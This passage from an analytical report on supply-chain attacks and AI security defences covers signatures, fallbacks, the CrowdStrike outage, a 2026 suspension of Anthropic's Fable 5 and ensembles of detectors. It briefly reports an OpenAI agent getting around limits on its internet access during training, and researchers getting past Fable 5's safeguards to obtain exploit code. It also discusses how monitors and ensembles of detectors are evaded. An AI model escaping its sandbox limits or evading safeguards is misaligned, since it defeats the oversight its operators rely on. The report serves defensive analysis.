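### Signatures and reproducible builds

A digital signature shows that a file was signed with the supplier's key and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures could have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, which the attackers uploaded to PyPI without using the normal pipeline, but only if customers had insisted on proof that a release came from that pipeline. They didn't help SolarWinds customers, because the company's own systems signed the malicious updates. They also didn't help in October, when LiteLLM's pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, as the company put it.

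That October failure is informative because LiteLLM had strengthened its pipeline after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes the new controls, which included signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Earlier in the week of the failure, the team had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could send out fixes every day. The attacker had stolen both engineers' keys and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

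A reproducible build produces the same program every time someone compiles the same source code. Independent checkers can then compare their own build with the published one to detect anything added while the supplier was building or publishing it. This would probably have caught both LiteLLM attacks, since the malware was missing from the official source code each time. It could have caught the SolarWinds attack too, but outsiders couldn't run the comparison because Orion's source code was private. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in separate environments and comparing the results.

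Signatures and reproducible builds would not have stopped Witty or the Kaseya attack, because the flaws were in the genuine products. Similarly, a signature on an AI model can show that a customer has the file the developer released, but not that the training data was clean. Customers who can use a model only through an API have no file to check.

### Waiting before installing

PyPI recommends that programmers set their software to ignore new releases for a set time, such as three days. This would have protected them from both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. It would have done almost nothing against the SolarWinds attack, which stayed hidden for months. Waiting to install ISS's patch would have made the Witty attack worse.

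The customer can also fix the exact version of every component, which programmers call pinning. LiteLLM's official packaged images were unaffected in March because their developers had done this. Pinning usually identifies a version by its label, which the Trivy attackers exploited by moving the labels to malicious code. Aqua now advises users to specify a fingerprint of the code instead.

Another option is for suppliers to send each release to a small group first, which also limits the damage from faulty updates that involve no attacker. If only 1% of LiteLLM's March downloads had gone ahead, about 1,200 copies would have gone out instead of 119,000. But PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, and if reports had fallen in the same proportion, the expected number would have been 0.13, so a small first group helps only if somebody examines what the release does there. The supplier's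 release system also enforces the stages, so an intruder who controls that system may be able to skip them, but not a waiting period set by the customer.

Delaying updates conflicts with the main advantage of a shared service, which is speed. Cloudflare's customers benefited when it switched on rules against the PHP flaws before the patch was due. PyPI suggests exempting urgent security fixes from the delay. That is a sensible compromise for most software, but an attacker who controls a supplier's releases could label a malicious one as urgent.

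### Giving the tool less access

Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job needs, would have broken the chain between Trivy and LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff explain that every step in LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, so a scanner that didn't need to publish anything could read the publishing keys. In October, a key that allowed the agent platform only to propose changes would have been far less useful to an intruder than the owner's key.

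SolarWinds customers could have limited the damage by stopping their Orion servers from contacting unknown addresses. CISA, the US cyber agency, said in 2021 that blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware, but that this wasn't practical for every agency.

Least privilege is harder to apply to tools that need extensive access to work. Kaseya VSA had to run programs on clients' machines, and a firewall has to inspect network traffic. An AI agent that responds to intrusions on its own must also be able to disconnect machines from the network. Customers could still block it from reading stored passwords and require a person to approve actions that affect many machines.

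### Watching the watcher

A compromised tool can't reliably report on itself. Trivy's scan results looked normal while it was stealing keys, so detecting the theft would have required another program to monitor what Trivy did, such as the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. The records of that activity also need to be kept where the tool and its administrators can't delete them. In the October LiteLLM attack, the intruder used a third engineer's account to erase the records of the malicious release.

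The way people discovered these attacks suggests that such monitoring was rare or ineffective. The security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds attack while investigating a theft of its own tools, after its staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. A researcher warned others about LiteLLM in March because the malware crashed his computer. If the malware had worked smoothly, the exposure might have lasted much longer than a few hours.

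Both 2026 attack chains also included a known leak that the owner hadn't fully closed. Aqua left some keys working after the first Trivy intrusion, and LiteLLM left its master key working from May to October. Cancelling every exposed key at once would have taken very little effort and would probably have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM and the October one.

### Why more vendors can mean more ways in

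Using several vendors can mean that different organisations rely on different products, or that each organisation runs several of them. These two arrangements have opposite effects on the risk of a compromised tool.

In the earlier example, five vendors each served 200 of the thousand organisations, and each vendor had a 2% chance a year of an intruder taking over its updates. If every organisation instead installs all five products and gives each one full access to its systems, takeovers are no more frequent, but each one reaches all thousand organisations instead of 200. The average number exposed rises from 20 a year to 100.

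That last figure counts an organisation twice if two vendors fail in the same year. The average number of organisations exposed at least once a year is 96. If the four extra products can only read copies of suspicious files, and can't see passwords or change anything, most of this added risk disappears. A customer who wants a second opinion should therefore give the second product much less access than the first.

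Splitting organisations among vendors also works less well if the products share a component. If all five vendors use the same AI gateway, and that gateway also has a 2% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that all thousand organisations are exposed that year rises from about 3 in a billion to 2%. Companies often install a gateway to use models from several providers, so it may hold the access keys for all of them.

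## When a shared defence breaks or is withdrawn

A malicious update requires an intruder, but a supplier's mistake or a letter from a government can also cut off thousands of customers. Both have happened to customers of security companies since 2024.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon runs a sensor program on each customer's computers. The company changes what the sensor looks for by sending it small content files. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

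According to the analysis CrowdStrike published that August, the failure occurred because a new type of detection expected 21 inputs but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier content files allowed any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list. Because the sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

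CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the file because it also assumed there were 21 inputs. The company's earlier tests had all used the accept-anything setting, and it relied on those results when it released later files. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor itself, but CrowdStrike sent content files to all of them at once.

Withdrawing the file didn't help most of the machines that already had it, because they crashed again whenever they started. Staff usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. Over 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were running again after six days, and about 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Meanwhile, criminals sent out fake repair tools.

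The outage shows a weakness in the case for uniform protection, which relies on one supplier being able to repair everyone's defence quickly. CrowdStrike corrected its mistake in little over an hour, but the machines that had crashed could not receive the correction. They made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a security product can run on a small share of the world's computers and still disrupt many essential services at once.

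CrowdStrike now sends content files out in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also fixed the tool that checks those files, made the sensor count its inputs before reading them, and hired outside firms to review its code. Microsoft built a way to repair Windows machines remotely when they can't start. It also asked security vendors to release updates gradually and began developing ways for their products to work outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the machine.

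### An order about foreign nationals

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping attackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone. All its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

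The government didn't publish its legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it was probably a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he calls this authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American he suspects that the administration's real goal was to block everyone (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*).

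Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that more than 100 American institutions qualified. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating to return Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

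### The government's reasons and the experts' letter

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of talks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

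A second reason for the export limits may have been a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's finding was. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. But this doesn't address the government's wider worry that someone who got past the safeguards once might do so again and reach more dangerous abilities.

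On 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote to the government asking it to lift the order. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports about 100 signatories by the next evening, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports nearly 150 by 16 June. Many signatories run or advise companies that sell security products. The signatories feared that AI companies would respond to the order by removing abilities that defenders use every day.

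The letter also described the models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and critics used this against it. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, as saying that the letter's claims "contradict each other". If other models are nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less than the letter implied. Korman added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

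### What defenders lost

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that even before the order, Fable 5 passed many security questions to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, O'Connor (2026) describes weeks of testing in which almost any hint of security triggered the switch. Security teams using Fable 5 were therefore often getting answers from Opus 4.8, which they could still use after the order. The order also didn't cover the Opus models on which CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and others had built services.

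Losing Mythos 5 mattered more to the few organisations that had it, but they had used it for only three days. Some of Anthropic's partners, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview (The Next Web, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access Anthropic had recently offered it. Scientific American gives the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed as an example of what defenders stood to lose, but those flaws were found with Mythos Preview, before the order.

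The work that stopped was therefore mostly flaw-finding with Mythos 5 and companies' early trials of Fable 5. There is no public evidence that a commercial product stopped detecting attacks. Ashish Tandon, who runs the web security company Indusface, told Business Standard that teams had lost access overnight to a technology they already used in production, but he did not name a defensive system that failed.

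The Next Web reports that developers and researchers went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 also got attention as a replacement, for example in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026). Neither report shows how many security teams switched or how much worse their results were.

No breach has been publicly tied to the gap, but that is weak evidence that it was harmless. An attacker could have broken in months later through a flaw that a defender would have found in June, and nobody would be able to link the breach to the gap. Still, the effect was probably small. Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks that spring, so stopping all of that work for 19 days would have delayed over 4,000 findings. It would have delayed fewer repairs, because open-source maintainers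 already had far more reports than they could handle.

The withdrawal would have affected many more working defences if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models or come a year after Fable 5's release. Before restoring access, Anthropic added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests, so anyone who depended on Fable 5 for such work needed to test it again.

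### OpenAI's pause in September

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported.

Inference means running a trained model, and tool use lets the model search logs or operate other programs. Taken literally, the statement could have covered agents that defend OpenAI's customers, and those agents would be much less useful without tools. However, the Associated Press and others described a pause in training, and no security company is known to have lost a product or service because of it. The pause probably applied to OpenAI's internal work, although the quoted wording doesn't make this clear.

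### Three kinds of fallback

A fallback is a second way of doing a job when the usual one stops. For an AI defence, it can be another provider's model, an open-weight model on the organisation's own computers, or a tool that follows fixed rules.

| Fallback | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second provider's model | One provider has an outage, or an order names only that provider's models | An order could cover several providers, and the second may be full |
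| An open-weight model run locally | No provider is available, or the internet connection fails | The organisation needs its own hardware and staff |
| Rule-based tools | No suitable AI model is available | They miss attacks that their rules don't describe |

Tandon points out that nobody can revoke an open-weight model that a company runs itself, and he recommends treating models as interchangeable. An open-weight replacement may be some months behind the best closed models. O'Connor adds that Chinese open models have their own content restrictions, which could interrupt an analysis. An organisation that uses such a model through its maker's cloud service can lose access again.

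Rule-based tools need far less computing power than a large model and can keep blocking known attacks while analysts deal with the rest. But they are a poor substitute for a model that investigates alerts, and they can also break, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty file of detection instructions.

None of the three would have kept Delta's computers running in July 2024, because the failed defence had crashed the machines it protected. Recovering from such a failure requires spare machines that don't run the same product, or paper procedures that staff can follow.

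### Making a fallback usable

A contract with a second provider is of little use if nobody has tried switching. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and false-alarm rates can differ greatly. At the rates Anand and colleagues measured in one alert-sorting test, a team that switched from GPT-5 to a Gemini model during an emergency could go from about 80 false alarms per thousand harmless sections to about 800. The team could discover this beforehand by running the second model on last month's alerts.

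The team also needs permission to use the fallback. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which defenders get their strongest security models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A team that applies only after losing its main model may spend the emergency waiting for approval. The team should also check that the fallback's provider can legally handle the organisation's logs and messages.

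Few companies seem to have prepared this way. Pixee's *A Regulator Can Switch Off Your AI Model in an Afternoon* argues that almost no teams had listed the model as a dependency, put someone in charge of it and tested a replacement. Pixee sells tools for fixing code and gives no survey data to support this. O'Connor advises security teams to keep an inventory of the models they use and plan for losing any of them.

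A customer must also decide what happens if the fallback fails. An email filter can let every message through, which exposes staff to phishing, or hold every message until the filter recovers, which stops business. A hospital might let messages through to its emergency department and hold attachments sent to its accounts office.

### When everyone switches at once

A fallback that would work well for one organisation can fail if the others all need it on the same day. Suppose three groups of providers handle 45%, 40% and 15% of all defensive work, and each could handle 20% more than it does now. If the first group fails, the other two can take on only 11 of its 45 percentage points, which leaves about three-quarters of its work uncovered.

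If one of *n* equally large providers fails, each of the others must be able to take on an extra 1/(*n* − 1) of its normal load. That is 100% extra with two providers, 50% with three and 11% with ten. Two providers can fully back each other up only if each keeps half its capacity unused, which is expensive when that capacity is scarce AI chips.

In July 2026, a surge in demand led the Chinese company Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model within days of launch, because it had nearly reached capacity. Broadband Breakfast's *China's New AI Model Halts New Subscriptions as Demand Swamps Capacity* (2026) shows that the rush came from the model's popularity and was unrelated to Fable 5. But Moonshot gave priority to existing subscribers, so a defender who had signed up in advance would have fared better than one who tried to join in an emergency. Kimi K3 is open-weight,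 but running it locally would have been hard because its 2.8 trillion parameters require far more hardware than most organisations own.

Overload also makes backups less reliable than they look on paper. Suppose a main service and its backup are each unavailable for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for less than one hour a year. But if the backup is overloaded during half of the main service's downtime, the customer is unprotected for about 44 hours a year, even though the backup is almost always available when the main service is working.

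A fallback that can do only part of the work leaves a backlog. Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day and its fallback can sort 6,000. After a 19-day outage, 76,000 alerts are waiting. If the restored main service can sort 12,000 a day, clearing the backlog takes another 38 days because 10,000 new alerts still arrive each day. During that time, an alert about a real intruder may sit unread. The company can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand which alerts the fallback will handle first.

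Reserved capacity is the most direct protection against a rush, but a provider that sells the same spare capacity to a hundred customers can't serve them all at once. A buyer should ask how many other customers have been promised the same capacity. An organisation that already has the machines to run an open-weight model can avoid this competition. Organisations could also use their fallback for a small part of their ordinary work, which would test it every day and keep an account open, though it wouldn't by itself guarantee capacity for the rest.

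## Combining several models in one defence

When several models examine the same item, the provider needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision to block it or let it through. An any-alarm rule blocks the item if at least one model flags it, a majority rule blocks it if most do, and a unanimous rule blocks it only if all do.

### Three models and three rules

Suppose three models each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of harmless items. If their errors are independent, a defence that raises an alarm whenever any model does will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. It will also wrongly flag 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, of harmless items, because each model adds its own false alarms.

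But real models' errors overlap. Suppose instead that all three models miss the same 5% of attacks, and that their other misses are independent. Each model still misses 10% in total, but the any-alarm rule now misses just over 5%, about 50 times as many as before. With ten such models, the rule would still miss 5% of attacks and would wrongly flag 18% of harmless items.

| Rule | Attacks missed if misses are independent | Attacks missed if 5% are invisible to all | Harmless items flagged |
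|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Any alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Unanimous | 27.1% | 19.2% | Under 0.001% |

Shared blind spots weaken the any-alarm rule most. With the invisible attacks included, the majority rule misses only slightly more than the any-alarm rule and raises a fiftieth as many false alarms. This comparison makes the majority rule look better than it is, because it treats false alarms as independent. Anand and colleagues found that models share false alarms more often than chance would produce. If 0.5% of harmless items looked suspicious to all three models, the majority rule would flag at least that many.

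The best rule also depends on what happens after an alarm. The any-alarm rule suits a code review before release, where a false alarm takes some of a programmer's time but a missed flaw reaches every user. A unanimous rule makes more sense for an automatic action that could do harm, such as disconnecting a hospital's server. Cloudflare's flaw-finding process, in which a second model tries to disprove the first one's findings, is close to a unanimous rule.

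### The limit on averaging

Some services average the models' suspicion scores instead of counting votes. The benefit depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated, according to Nagaraj and Lee's formula for averaged monitors. In the example with invisible attacks, the correlation between two models' misses is about 0.47. If the errors in their scores were equally correlated, averaging three models would leave 65% of a single model's error variance, and adding more models could never bring it below 47%. Three such models would reduce the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred about as much as 2.1.

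Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that read the same activity log. An intruder who falsifies the log misleads all five, and adding a sixth monitor that reads the same log won't help.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, shared noise slows detection but doesn't prevent it, because the monitors can keep gathering evidence. But if no monitor measures what the attacker changes, further observations don't help. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitors that draw on separate sources. For AI agents, they suggest recording the actions an agent attempts as well as the results, because a harmful action that a safeguard blocks will appear only in the record of attempts.

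### Ensembles under attack

The classic tests of ensembles used image classifiers, and the attackers knew exactly how the defence worked. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors of altered images and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. They had to change an image by 0.11 on their scale to fool the undefended classifier and by 0.18 to fool the classifier and all three detectors, which was still too small a change for a person to see.

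Overlap between the detectors explains much of this. Evasions that the team made for Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled Feinman and colleagues' detector 92% of the time, but evasions made for Feinman's fooled Metzen's only 18% of the time. Adding Feinman's detector to Metzen's would therefore help very little, while adding Metzen's to Feinman's could help a lot.

He and colleagues also tested a defence whose two parts the designers had chosen to cover each other's weaknesses. The defence had classified over 99% of images correctly when the attacks weren't designed to fool it. The team fooled it on every image they tried, and on one of two image collections the combination was easier to fool than its stronger part alone.

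*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined 13 published defences, three of which combined several models. Pang and colleagues trained models to disagree about which wrong answers were most likely. Verma and Swami gave each model a different yes-or-no question about the image. Sen and colleagues took a majority vote of three models that calculated with different numerical precision.

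| Ensemble | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under an attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 2019 | 48% | 0% |
| Verma and Swami, 2019 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Sen and colleagues, 2020 | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The last row understates the fall, because the original test allowed larger changes to the images than the later one. In Pang's case, the designers stopped their own test attacks too early, so the ensemble looked much stronger than it was. Pang's method also has no direct use in a detector, because a detector has only one possible wrong output for an attack.

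Later researchers trained the models in an ensemble not to share weaknesses. With the method in *DVERGE* (2020), only 3% to 6% of the evasions that fooled one model also fooled another. *TRS* (2021) added a theory of when evasions transfer between models. Its method trains the models so that the input changes that most harm one have little effect on the others, and so that each responds smoothly to small input changes. More recent papers, such as *Learning from Peers* (2025), continue this work.

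An ensemble may be weak even if evasions rarely transfer between its members, because an attacker can design an evasion against the combined verdict. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns that trying evasions made for other models is a weak test of a defence, since even the best of them usually work less than half the time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which includes a newer review of the field, concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

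These results probably overstate the danger for security products, because the attackers had full access to the defence and images are easier to alter than cyberattacks.

The code-review experiment by Sun and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much combining language models helps. After the kind of edit that worked best against each model, GPT-5-mini still caught about 53% of flaws and GPT-4o about 13%. If the same kind of edit was the worst for both, flagging code whenever either model did would catch between 53% and 66% of flaws. It would also wrongly flag at least 54% of harmless code, since GPT-5-mini alone already flagged that much.

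### Models that read the same code differently

An ensemble can also get variety by giving similar models the same item in different forms. Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, trained small language models to find flaws in C and C++ functions. One model read the code as text, another read a tree of its grammatical structure, and a third read a map of the order in which its steps can run.

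The text model did best on memory errors, the map model on flaws in timing and resource use, and the tree model on faulty error handling. The text model alone classified 73% of functions correctly, and a majority vote of the three models raised that to 75%. Flagging a function if the text model or both of the others flagged it raised accuracy to 78%.

The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because Grasso and colleagues chose the mixed rule after studying the models' errors on the test functions. They also report that precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 72% to 77% with the mixed rule. This figure and the matching detection rates may be averages over flawed and harmless functions. If they described only the flawed functions, the mixed rule would have raised fewer false alarms than the text model, which is impossible because the mixed rule flags everything the text model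 flags.

Half the functions in the test were flawed, compared with about 5% in the collection they came from. At that lower rate, a detector that was right 78% of the time on both flawed and sound functions would, in every thousand functions, catch about 40 of the 51 flawed ones and raise about 209 false alarms, so five of every six alarms would be wrong. The models were also far smaller than those in current security products, so the experiment is better evidence about rules for combining verdicts than about the accuracy of today's tools.

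### Several antivirus engines at once

Defenders have a longer record of combining competing antivirus products. In 2008 Jon Oberheide, Evan Cooke and Farnam Jahanian of the University of Michigan described CloudAV, which sent files to ten antivirus engines and two tools that watched how programs behaved. They ran it on a campus network for more than six months and tested it on 7,220 malicious files collected over a year. CloudAV detected 98% of the files, and its coverage of recent threats was 35% better than a single engine's.

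Part of this benefit came from timing. A single engine took 48 days on average to detect a new threat, while a customer with ten engines was protected as soon as the fastest vendor had analysed it. Most of the files were ordinary malware, though, and the test doesn't show how well the combination would detect files that an attacker had first tested on all ten engines.

Vendors can lose this variety by copying each other. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab reported that it had deliberately labelled ten harmless files as malicious and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a website that shows many engines' verdicts on the same file. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products flagged them. Kaspersky acknowledged that some products might have flagged the files independently, but thought the shared verdicts had clearly influenced others. A customer who counted those 14 detections as independent opinions would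 have been misled.

### Checks that aren't language models

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same mistakes. Checks that don't learn from examples may find some of the flaws that such models share, and each kind of check suits different flaws.

| Check | How it works | Faults it finds best | What it tends to miss |
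|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs | Crashes and memory errors | Code that the inputs never reach, and wrong results that don't cause a crash |
| Static analysis | Applies fixed rules to the code without running it | Known patterns, such as a missing length check | Flaws that no rule describes |
| Formal proof | Shows mathematically that the code meets a written requirement | Any violation of that requirement | Anything the requirement leaves out |

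A weak check of a different kind can add more than another strong model. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and three language models all miss the same 50. A fourth model with the same blind spots finds none of the 50, even if it catches 90% of flaws overall. A fuzzer that finds only 30% of flaws, independently of which ones the models miss, finds about 15 of the 50. The fuzzer also adds few false alarms, because a crash is evidence that something is wrong.

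This depends on choosing a check that suits the fault. In a test by Grasso and colleagues, Flawfinder, a simple static analysis tool, judged 53% of functions correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%. Formal proof is much more reliable but needs a precise requirement. If nobody writes down that customers may see only their own invoices, a proof that the program meets its requirements won't reveal that they can see everyone's. Ghanem therefore leaves people to decide what a specification should require.

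Fuzzing and proof mostly help to find flaws before an attack. For detecting attacks, the closest equivalent is a fixed control, such as a list of the programs allowed to run on a machine. A program that isn't on the list stays blocked even if a model classifies it as harmless.

### When a model relies on a tool's word

Many products pass a static analyser's results to a language model, which then decides whether the code is safe. The model can then repeat the analyser's errors, when the two would otherwise make separate ones. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested 11 configurations of models from four vendors on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair a flawed function and its repaired version. They gave the models either true notes from an analyser or invented notes with false claims that a safety check was present or missing.

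True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier trial, one of the models made no mistakes in 337 statements about the structure of programs, so the analyser's notes may have given the models information they could already work out without it.

False reassurances did more harm than false warnings. One DeepSeek model caught 75% of flawed functions when it had true notes and 64% when the notes wrongly said the missing check was there. In a follow-up test, four of seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false reassurances.

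When asked in a separate request only to check the claims, the model rejected 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false warnings. Liu and Gao then gave it a list of the claims that this check had rejected, which raised its detection rate on new examples from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by only six percentage points, which could be chance. The initial gain from telling the model to be sceptical mostly disappeared when they repeated the test. Letting the model judge the code before it saw the notes also did little to protect it.

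Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so their results don't show how often real analysers wrongly report that code is safe. The results do suggest that a provider should keep the tool's verdict separate from the model's and flag the code if either finds a problem. That way, the model won't miss a flaw because the tool wrongly cleared it.

### What each verdict costs and who settles disagreements

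The voting rule also affects how many models must examine each item. Suppose the three models in the example receive 100,000 items a day, including 100 attacks, and 5% of attacks are invisible to all three. The provider runs the models one after another and stops once the remaining votes can't change the decision.

| Rule | Model verdicts a day | Attacks missed a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
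| One model alone | 100,000 | 10 | 1,998 |
| Any alarm | About 293,900 | 5 | 5,875 |
| Majority | About 203,900 | 6 | 118 |
| Unanimous | About 102,200 | 19 | 1 |

At one cent a verdict, the daily cost is $1,000 for one model, about $2,040 for the majority rule and about $2,940 for the any-alarm rule. The unanimous rule adds only about $22 to the cost of one model, because the second and third models check only the items that the previous one flagged. A second model therefore costs much less when it is used to remove false alarms than when it is used to find missed attacks.

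Analysts' time can cost far more than running the models. A provider might block anything that at least two models flag and ask analysts to review items that only one model flags. If all three models checked everything, analysts would have about 5,760 items to review a day, and on average fewer than one would be an attack. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 480 hours a day. The provider could reduce the work by reviewing only items for which a mistake would be especially harmful, such as programs about to run on a server that holds passwords.

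Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal the five attacks a day that all three models miss, because the models agree that those are harmless. Checking 1,000 random items a day that every model passed would find one of these attacks about every 19 days, even if the reviewers recognised every attack they saw. A different kind of check could examine all the passed items more cheaply and send a person only the ones it flags.

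Another language model could settle some disagreements, but it may side with the models it resembles, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues found when models judged each other's answers. A person who sees the models' verdicts first may follow the majority, so the provider should show the evidence before the verdicts. When several customers receive the same file, the provider's analysts can settle the disagreement once for all of them. The customer's staff are often better placed to judge an unusual payment or login, because they can ask the colleague who supposedly made it.

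## Making each deployment different

Running several models on every item is expensive, and an attacker can still look for an evasion that gets past their combined verdict. A provider can instead run a single, different copy of a model for each customer, so that an evasion designed for one copy may fail on another. Most practical experience with this kind of variation comes from ordinary software.

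### Random layouts in ordinary software

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued that computers were far more alike than they needed to be. A programming language leaves many details open, such as where a program keeps its data in memory, but manufacturers settle those details the same way on every machine. Forrest and colleagues proposed settling them at random, which would disrupt the many attacks that depend on them without affecting well-behaved programs. If attackers had to adapt every intrusion to a particular machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort.

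In a first trial, researchers changed a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. The new version added a random amount of unused space to the larger blocks of a program's working memory. This disrupted a known attack on a Linux printing program, and two other programs ran about as fast as before. But there were only eight possible amounts, so an attacker's guess would be right one time in eight.

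Operating systems such as Windows Vista later adopted address-space randomisation, or random memory placement. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested a Linux version on 32-bit computers, where the location they needed had 65,536 possible values. Their automated search took 216 seconds on average over ten trials, and 810 seconds at most. A critic in the *Dailydave mailing list archives* objected that the attack ran over a local network, where each try is very quick, and targeted a server that accepted 150 connections at once. But a search a hundred times slower would still have taken only six hours on average.

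Ten years later, *Effective Entropy* (2014) reported that the 32-bit version of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, offered 256 possible locations for a program's shared libraries. The 64-bit computers that Shacham and colleagues recommended allow about a trillion. Searching that many at the speed of their test would take over a century on average.

### Ways to vary a defensive model

A provider can make copies of a defensive model differ in several ways:

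- It can choose at random among several models or settings, either once for each customer or again for each item.
- It can give each copy secret instructions, or have each copy examine a different selection of features. One email filter might rely mostly on the sender's history and another on the links in the message.
- It can fine-tune each copy, which means training it a little further, on the customer's own messages or network records.
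- It can change any of these over time, so that an evasion stops working before the attacker has used it widely.

Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added random choices both when training a detector and when using it. This made a random forest harder to evade in tests on intrusion-detection and spam data, even though random forests already use some randomness. The result is encouraging because the data came from security, but a random forest is much simpler than a language model.

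A provider might manage to maintain 16 useful versions of a language model, but it could not maintain a trillion, so the protection has to come mostly from how the provider uses them.

### Why a random choice helps

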